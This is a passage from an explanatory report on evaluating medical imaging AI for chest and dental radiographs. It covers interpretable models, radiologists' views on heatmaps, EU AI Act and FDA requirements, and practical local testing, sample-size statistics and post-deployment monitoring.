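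Rudin also points out that users of an opaque model can't easily combine its output with what they know from elsewhere. Suppose a model gives a mass a 30% probability of cancer, and the radiologist knows that the patient's age doubles the odds. If the model has ignored age, the odds should rise from 0.43 to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. If the model has already inferred age from the image, the probability should stay at 30%, and a radiologist who adjusts it counts age twice. The radiologist couldn't be sure from a heatmap whether the model had already accounted for age.

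Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was using the word "portable" on chest films. She goes too far in claiming that this problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained one. In a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary network still estimates the concepts. If that network responded to the word, it would report "consolidation" on a film without any. A radiologist could see that the finding was wrong, but not that the word had caused it.

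Rudin considers two possible rules for high-stakes decisions:

- Nobody may deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well.
- Anyone who introduces an opaque model must report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Neither rule would ban an opaque model that is clearly more accurate, so Rudin is closer to her opponents than her title suggests. They disagree mostly about how often a readable model can match an opaque one. *The Allure of Simplicity* compares post hoc explanation, trust based on reliability, and interpretability by design, and considers the last the most promising. It is still unclear how often readable models can match opaque ones on medical images. The concept model that Rafferty and colleagues built for chest radiographs was more accurate than their opaque network, but that network may have been a weak point of comparison.

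The second rule would help, because buyers would see both figures. Companies now have little reason to publish them. According to Rudin, they profit from keeping models secret and don't necessarily bear the consequences when a prediction is wrong.

### Patients unlike those in the trial

Cinà and colleagues note that trials often include unrepresentative patients and that their results can quickly go out of date. Rudin points out that a model may have to make predictions for cases very different from anything in its training data.

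Suppose a trial of chest radiograph software includes 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have had part of a lung removed. The software is right for 10 of these 20 patients (50%) and for 931 of the other 980 (95%). Its overall accuracy is 94%, but that figure is of very little use to a radiologist assessing a patient who has had this surgery. The accuracy for the subgroup is more relevant, though with only 20 patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. For rarer conditions, the trial may include no patients.

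Testing has real limits for unusual patients, but an explanation doesn't necessarily make up for them. Researchers are unlikely to have tested the heatmap method on such patients either, and an unusual image could cause errors in the heatmap as well as in the model's output. A measurement would be more useful, because the radiologist can see when the software has put a point in the wrong place. Otherwise, the safest course is to recognize that the patient is unusual and give the software's output less weight.

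Explanations may do more good before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers use them to discard clinically implausible models early, which would spare patients and save money. They also argue that a hospital can ask for both testing and explanations rather than choose between them. The two sides nearly agree on this point, because Ghassemi and her co-authors accept explanations for studying a model's general behavior.

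### What radiologists ask for

*To explain or not to explain?* reports an argument that health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how that information was produced. Radiologists in Thailand expressed a similar view in interviews but still wanted to know why the software had flagged something.

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports what 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts said about software for chest X-rays. The radiologists had all used such software for four years and read about 31 chest films a day. They considered the heatmap and the confidence level the most essential information, though one was "mainly interested in the heatmap" and cared little about the confidence level.

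Several radiologists said they read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, look at the software's output and then return to the film to compare. Many therefore wanted to switch the heatmap on only after their own reading. They also asked for a label on each highlighted area, and one found it annoying when the software made a separate heatmap for every tiny finding.

The interview participants may have wanted different things from a "heatmap." One radiologist valued it for showing which areas the software flagged as suspicious and how suspicious it rated each one. A box with a confidence level can show that too. But the same radiologist also said that seeing what the AI had seen boosted their confidence, and showing that requires a faithful explanation. Participants may also have been picturing different things, because some products may use the word for a localized output in color and the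 interviewers didn't show everyone the same display.

Much of what the radiologists wanted is available without an explanation of the model's reasoning:

| What radiologists asked for | What could provide it |
|---|---|
| Where each suspected finding is | A labeled box, outline or colored area |
| How certain the model is | A confidence level, with instructions on how to read it |
| Why the model flagged the area | A measurement for a few findings, but nothing reliable for most |
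| Which findings it handles well or badly | Sensitivity and specificity for each finding |
| A way to report errors that keep recurring, such as nipple shadows | A button in the viewing software |

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong warn that heatmaps can look plausible without reliably explaining a prediction, and recommend presenting them as cues rather than proof. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that many explanation methods risk adding more uncertainty. One of the AI experts in the interviews pointed out, for example, that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

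Heatmaps also take time to read. In a usability test that Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite, radiologists took 14 seconds (33%) longer per report with AI, largely because they looked at the heatmaps. The difference was not statistically significant. For someone who reads 31 films a day, it would add about seven minutes.

The interviews are better evidence of what experienced users want than of how common each wish is. The interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps, confidence and error reporting, so these topics were bound to come up. They didn't interview radiologists who had never used the software or had stopped using it. Most participants also believed that doctors more often trust AI too little than too much. Experiments in which readers followed wrong advice give some reason to doubt this.

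There is less evidence on such wishes in dentistry. *Can artificial intelligence in orthopantomography advance dental diagnostics through automated image analysis?* describes a study of 102 dentists, dental staff, developers and patients, in which 81.4% wanted explicit patient consent before any use of AI and 74.5% wanted full transparency about how it handles sensitive health data. Both demands are reasonable, but a practice could meet them with software that doesn't explain any of the marks it makes on an image.

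### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Under the EU's device rules, this applies to most software that helps diagnose disease, including programs that mark caries or lung nodules. Three articles of the Act matter most here:

| Article | What it requires | Does it cover diagnostic imaging software? |
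|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, usually the manufacturer, must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |
| 14 | The system's design must let people oversee it, interpret its output correctly and override it | Yes, from August 2, 2028 |
| 86 | The organization that uses the system must explain its role in certain decisions to the people affected | Usually not |

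In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and changed the dates when its high-risk rules apply. According to the law firm CMS, the rules now apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027 to the standalone uses listed in Annex III.

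Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation of individual outputs. As adopted in 2024, it requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This clause doesn't clearly oblige the manufacturer to add that ability if the system lacks it. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help people understand an output. A program that draws labeled boxes and comes with good instructions could therefore probably comply without heatmaps, although regulators and courts have yet to apply these articles to such software.

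Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but awareness may not be enough, since wrong suggestions have misled even physicians trained in AI.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 belongs to the affected person, who for a medical decision would be the patient. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the patient is entitled to learn the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A dentist could explain that the software marked a tooth, that an examination confirmed a cavity, and that they therefore recommended a filling. The wording does not clearly require an explanation of which pixels raised the score.

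Most patients who have a radiograph won't have this right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits it to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk by a separate route, because it is a medical device. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency may be an exception, since Annex III includes emergency triage. It is unclear whether this would extend to a program that moves urgent radiographs to the top of a reading list.

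AlgoSoc adds that Article 86 applies only where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives no right to an explanation. The relevant GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it will seldom apply when a dentist examines the patient and makes the decision. Rudin noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", which leaves the same question open under the AI Act.

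In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's list of regulated products, as part of a wider revision of the device rules. The Omnibus made a similar move for machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the full high-risk rules therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead. If the EU adopts the proposal for medical devices, Articles 13 and 14 of the Act would stop applying directly to diagnostic software, and manufacturers' duties would depend on the revised device rules. The current device rules already require instructions that describe a device's performance and remaining risks.

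### What US rules require

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify, however good its explanations are.

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, its performance, its limitations and, when available, its logic. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that labels describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. Neither document is legally binding, and neither requires a reason for each output.

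The FDA cleared ChestView US and Overjet Caries Assist, although their boxes and outlines don't explain why an area was flagged. Clearance therefore doesn't show that a product can explain its flags. If a vendor advertises heatmaps as explanations, a hospital or practice should ask whether anyone has tested that they reflect how that product reaches its results on that type of image.

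## What can a hospital or dental practice test for itself?

Hospitals and dental practices usually can't inspect the weights of a commercial product, but they can run it on their own images and count its errors. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main organization of US radiologists, approved a guideline on imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. In it, the ACR advises practices to test each product locally, agree beforehand on what performance is acceptable, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The guideline comes from expert consensus. Evidence supports some of its recommendations, while others rest on reasoning.

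### What the maker's documents contain

The cheapest check is to compare the product's intended use with the patients and machines at the site. For products cleared in the US, the FDA publishes a summary that the maker writes. These are some details from the summaries of two products, one for chest radiographs and one for dental radiographs:

| | ChestView US (2025) | Overjet Caries Assist (2023) |
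|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with symptoms such as cough or pain, or with suspected findings | Aged 12 or over, with permanent teeth |
| Users | Radiologists and emergency physicians | Licensed dentists |
| Company's own test | 3,884 cases | 1,293 bitewings and 1,314 periapical radiographs |
| Results by type of finding | AUROC from 0.92 to 0.97 for four categories | Sensitivity for new and secondary caries, and for enamel and dentin caries |
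| Images it may not handle | Exams outside the intended use or with missing information | Untested sensors, small images, wrongly rotated images |

Using ChestView US to screen people without symptoms or suspected findings would be outside its intended use. A hospital should also check what each performance figure covers. The AUROC of 0.973 for "pleural space abnormality" combines effusion and pneumothorax, and effusions can be far more common. In the Stanford films that Chapagai and colleagues used, 169 showed an effusion and 16 a pneumothorax. With those numbers, software that found 95% of the effusions and only half of the pneumothoraces would still find 91% of the two combined. A hospital that cares most about pneumothorax should ask for a separate figure.

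Overjet's summary in the FDA document is fairly detailed, but it doesn't describe the training images or give the number of practices that supplied the test images. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the test was an external validation. Overjet analyzed its results by age, sex and sensor but didn't include the figures. A dentist with a Schick sensor can see that Overjet tested the software on that brand, but not how well it performed.

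The summary also includes a reader study in which 14 dentists read 330 bitewings with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 67.1% to 83.1% for new caries, but only from 51.2% to 55.8% for secondary caries, which occur next to existing restorations. A practice whose patients have many fillings can expect less help than the overall figures indicate.

Similar products can have different age limits. Smile Dx, a dental program that the FDA cleared in May 2025, is for patients aged 22 or over. Its clearance summary lists Pearl's Second Opinion as suitable from age 12, yet describes the two products' age limits as identical. Buyers are therefore better off taking such limits from a product's own indications for use. Even recent summaries can give few details about the test patients. For Iris, an image-quality checker that the FDA cleared in April 2026, Overjet describes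 them only as male and female, from various regions and age groups.

The FDA can clear a product without comparing it with a competing product that does the same job. For example, Gleamer's comparison product for ChestView US was Aorta-CAD, which marks calcification and widening of the aorta.

A buyer can put the remaining questions to the maker:

- Which institutions supplied the training images, and did any of them also supply test images?
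- How accurate is the software on our machines and in our main patient groups?
- Who set the reference standard, and did they have anything besides the image, such as a CT scan?
- Which errors do existing customers report most often?
- What changed in each version?

The ACR encourages makers to provide much of this, including summaries of the training data, results by subgroup and notes on each version. It also encourages them to indicate which parts of the input most influenced the output, where regulation allows.

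### Running the software on local cases

Even complete documents describe how the software performed elsewhere. Christoph Wald, who chairs ACR's informatics commission, says in Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that AI doesn't necessarily work in a practice as it did in pre-market testing. He is summarizing experience as an ACR official, and ACR runs programs that address the problem. Measurements on research models support his statement, since a threshold set at one hospital can miss almost every case of edema at another.

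The local test should use consecutive cases, such as every eligible chest film from March. Radiologists who pick cases from memory will probably choose the striking ones, which are also easier for the software. Consecutive cases also contain disease at the local rate, so they show what share of the software's flags will be right in daily use. The ACR advises including images from different machines and protocols and of varying quality. If a finding is rare, the hospital can add older confirmed cases but should use them only to estimate sensitivity.

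The readers need to settle the reference standard before anyone sees the software's output. Suppose the software raises 40 flags and 20 are correct. If the readers see the flags first and accept 10 incorrect ones on faint shadows, the share of correct flags appears to be 75% instead of 50%. Rechecking only the cases where the readers and the software disagree also biases the result in the software's favor. A recheck can reclassify an apparent software error as correct, but errors that the readers and the software share go undetected.

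A dental practice testing imaging software could copy parts of the University of Florida study of Overjet's software. Caldwell and colleagues had two examiners read each bitewing before turning the software on, and both later reread 30 cases to check their own consistency. But the study left out restored surfaces, so its results don't cover secondary caries, on which the software did worst in Overjet's own bitewing test.

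Overjet's software found 67% of enamel lesions in Florida, compared with 74.4% in the company's own test, but the different images and reference standards could explain the gap. A site can avoid this problem by also scoring its own clinicians, working without the software, on the cases it uses to test the software. This shows whether the software finds lesions that staff miss, which matters more than whether it matches the maker's figure.

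The errors are more useful when the tester sorts them by type, machine and patient group. In this made-up test, the overall result hides a serious problem:

| | Nodules | Found by the software | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed X-ray machine | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Portable machine | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All films | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 10 films from the portable machine. But a tester who compares 20 subgroups will probably find one or two that look bad by chance. Testers can reduce this risk by naming the most important groups beforehand and confirming any surprising result on new cases.

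False flags deserve the same treatment. If half of them turn out to be nipple shadows, radiologists can learn to dismiss those quickly.

Some products, such as dentalXrai Pro with its high-sensitivity mode, let the user change how readily they report a finding. With ChestView US, a hospital could test the solid boxes alone and then the solid and dotted boxes together. A hospital or practice should choose a setting using half of its test cases and measure that setting's accuracy on the other half, because the setting that does best on one set of cases usually does less well on new ones. It should also ask the maker whether the product's clearance covers the new setting.

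### How many cases are enough?

The number of diseased cases determines how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. A 95% interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* diseased cases, a common formula is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

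This is what it gives when the software finds 80% of the cases:

| Found | 95% interval | Consecutive images needed if 5% show the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 200 |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,000 |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 4,000 |
| 640 of 800 | 77% to 83% | 16,000 |

Suppose the maker reports a sensitivity of 80%, and a hospital tests the software on 50 diseased cases. If the software detects 30 of them (60%), the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 72%, so the software probably does worse there. If it detects 36 (72%), the interval runs from 58% to 83%, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance. Fifty diseased cases are therefore enough to reveal a large drop in sensitivity but not a moderate one. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

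Manufacturers also test on limited numbers of cases. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists a pneumothorax triage program whose test included 139 positive cases and found a sensitivity of 94.2%, with an interval from 89.9% to 97.8%.

A complete failure takes far fewer films to detect. Ten films with known edema would very probably have revealed the failure of the research network that missed nearly all the edema at Stanford. If the network had kept its NIH sensitivity of 42%, it would have missed all ten in only about one test in 250.

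Several lesions in one patient provide less information than the same number in different patients, because they share anatomy, machine and exposure. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of lesions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of lesions per patient and ρ measures how similar the results are within a patient. With 50 carious surfaces, five per patient, and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so the test is about as informative as one with 28 independent lesions. This matters especially in dentistry, where one patient often has several cavities.

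### What a small dental practice can do

Suppose that a practice takes bitewings of 15 patients a week, and that the dentist opens a tooth and confirms decay in three of them. Collecting 50 confirmed cases would take about four months and collecting 200 would take about 15. Most small practices won't measure sensitivity precisely, but they can look for serious problems:

1. Compare the practice's sensors, image types and patients' ages with the product's documents.
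2. Run the software on at least ten older bitewings of teeth in which the dentist later found a cavity. If the true sensitivity were 80%, the software would find four or fewer out of ten less than 1% of the time.
3. Run it on 50 consecutive bitewings that the dentist has already charted, and count the flags that the dentist disagrees with. Overjet's published specificity implies about nine or ten false flags in 50 bitewings. If the dentist disputes 40, either the software is doing badly on these images or the dentist is missing decay.
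4. Keep these images and run them again after each update.

These numbers come from simple probability. A dentist could do all four steps in an afternoon or two if the product accepts old images.

The practice can also record what the dentist finds when opening a flagged tooth. After a year, it can calculate how often the flags that led to drilling were right. It can't measure sensitivity this way, because nobody opens a tooth that neither the dentist nor the software suspected.

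Dental practices can pool their cases to get a larger sample. Ten practices with 20 confirmed cases each would have 200 together, provided they all confirm decay in the same way. They should record the sensor used for every image, since a good pooled result could hide one practice where the software does badly. A dental school could organize this, and a group of practices with one owner could do so more easily.

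Radiology has a registry for this, Assess-AI. ACR (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and misplaced tubes, but none is dental. Assess-AI compares the software's results with the text of radiology reports, whereas many dentists record findings on a tooth chart. A dental registry would therefore have to collect charts in a common format. Preferably, it would also collect what dentists found when they treated the teeth.

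### Reading the image first

Gleamer and Overjet describe their products as concurrent reading aids, meaning the clinician can see the marks while reading. The comparison table for Smile Dx lists Pearl's Second Opinion as a second reader, which usually means the clinician finishes reading before looking at the marks. Clinicians can also read the image before looking at a concurrent aid's marks. ChestView US, for example, puts its boxes on a copy, so the radiologist can open the original first.

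The main argument for reading the image before seeing the model's output is that wrong suggestions sway clinicians, and a clinician who has already committed to a finding can weigh the suggestion against it. The evidence for this is indirect. In the 2025 experiment, student and qualified radiographers first judged each image without the output, and wrong output then lowered their accuracy only slightly. But no group saw the output from the start, so the experiment can't show that the order protected them. The ACR guideline contains no advice on reading order.

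If the radiologist also notes a preliminary finding before turning on the overlay, even just "normal" or "nodule, right upper lobe", the department has an independent reading to compare with the software's. Without this note, nobody can later tell whether the radiologist or the software found the nodule.

Reading the image before seeing the model's output may take longer than reading it afterward. A department could compare the two orders by alternating them weekly and recording reading times and errors confirmed later. Because errors are rare, a clear result on accuracy would take much longer to get than one on time.

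### Recording disagreements and checking unmarked images

ACR advises practices to log, in a standard form, when clinicians accept, reject or override the software's output. The log is most useful if it also contains the preliminary reading and what later turned out to be true. Suppose a department follows up 100 disagreements about whether a film shows a nodule:

| | Radiologist was right at first | Software was right |
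|---|---|---|
| Radiologist kept the first reading | 45 | 15 |
| Radiologist switched to the software's answer | 15 | 25 |

The radiologists' first readings were right in 60 of these cases and their final readings in 45 + 25 = 70, so the software led to a net gain of 10 correct readings. If the 15 harmful switches mostly involved one kind of finding, the department could warn its radiologists about it. Without the follow-up, the log would show the 40 switches but not whether they were correct.

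Reviewing disagreements between the radiologist and the software won't find disease that both missed. To find it, someone has to recheck a random sample of the films that the software left unmarked and the radiologist read as normal. Suppose in one year the software marks 80 real nodules, radiologists find 10 that it missed, and 5,000 films have no mark and a normal report. From the log, the software appears to have found 80 of 90 nodules, a sensitivity of 89%.

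A second radiologist then rechecks 200 of the 5,000 films and finds 2 nodules. This suggests about 50 missed nodules in all 5,000, which would make the software's sensitivity 80 out of 140, or 57%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 nodules. The 95% interval for missed nodules runs from about 14 to 180, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30% to 77%. Even so, the 89% is probably far too high.

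If the second radiologist finds nothing in 200 films, there could still be a nodule in up to about 1.5% of the unmarked films. That upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of films checked. The hospital can also look for patients who had a normal chest film and then a CT scan within a few months. The CT is a better reference than a second look at the same film, but these patients aren't a random sample, because doctors usually had a reason to order the CT.

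In a dental practice, a colleague could recheck 10 unmarked bitewings a month, or the dentist could recheck them after a few weeks without looking at the earlier chart. When a new cavity appears at a later visit, the dentist could also check whether a lesion was already visible on the previous bitewing.

### After a software update or a new machine

An AI product's performance can change without anyone noticing. ChestView US can run in the cloud and Overjet Caries Assist runs in a web browser, so a new version may arrive without anyone at the site installing it. The ACR advises practices to keep a list of their AI products with version numbers, and it advises makers to notify customers before releasing a new version. Caldwell and colleagues recommend repeating accuracy tests periodically.

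A fixed set of images gives the clearest comparison after an update. If the old version raised 62 flags on 100 stored images and the new one raises 85, the difference must come from the software, because the images are the same. A clinician can then review the flags that differ, which takes much less time than a new accuracy test.

A fixed set can't reveal the effect of a new X-ray machine, because the stored images come from the old one. To detect that effect, the site can track how often the software flags new images. Suppose it normally flags nodules on 60 of 500 chest films a month. Chance alone would keep the number between about 45 and 75 in most months. If the number rises to 95 after a new machine arrives, someone should review films from that machine. The cause may be harmless, such as a new lung clinic sending more patients. A steady rate doesn't prove that the software is still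 accurate, since it could miss more nodules and raise more false flags at the same time.

A change in technique, such as a new assistant taking bitewings at a poor angle, could also lead to more missed decay, because Overjet's caries software usually leaves heavily overlapping areas unmarked. Iris, the company's image-quality checker, flags such overlaps. In Overjet's test, it detected 90.8% of the bitewings with a quality problem. A practice can also count overlapping contacts by hand on 20 bitewings a month.

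Assess-AI automates part of this for hospitals. According to ACR's *Assess* page, it tracks imaging equipment, protocols and software versions. ACR updates its reports on each algorithm monthly, according to its *Assess AI Report User Guide*. Hospitals can compare their results with national figures and those of similar facilities. ACR introduced the registry in late 2024, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live, with dozens more preparing to join.

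The registry's main measure is how often the software agrees with the radiologist's report, which isn't the same as accuracy. If a radiologist accepts a false flag and reports a pneumothorax, the registry counts an agreement. It also counts one when both miss a real pneumothorax. A department whose radiologists follow the software more readily will show higher agreement, even if its diagnoses are worse. A sudden fall in agreement after an update is a good reason to investigate, but hospitals still need to recheck unmarked films and follow up disagreements.

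Someone also needs the authority to turn the software off. The ACR advises practices to decide this in advance and suggests considering specific stop rules for children, such as a sustained rise in how often clinicians override the software. A hospital could write similar rules for adults, such as to stop using a product if it finds fewer than 30 of the next 50 confirmed nodules, or if a new version misses any large pneumothorax that the old one found in the stored images. It's easier to agree on such limits before the department depends on the software.
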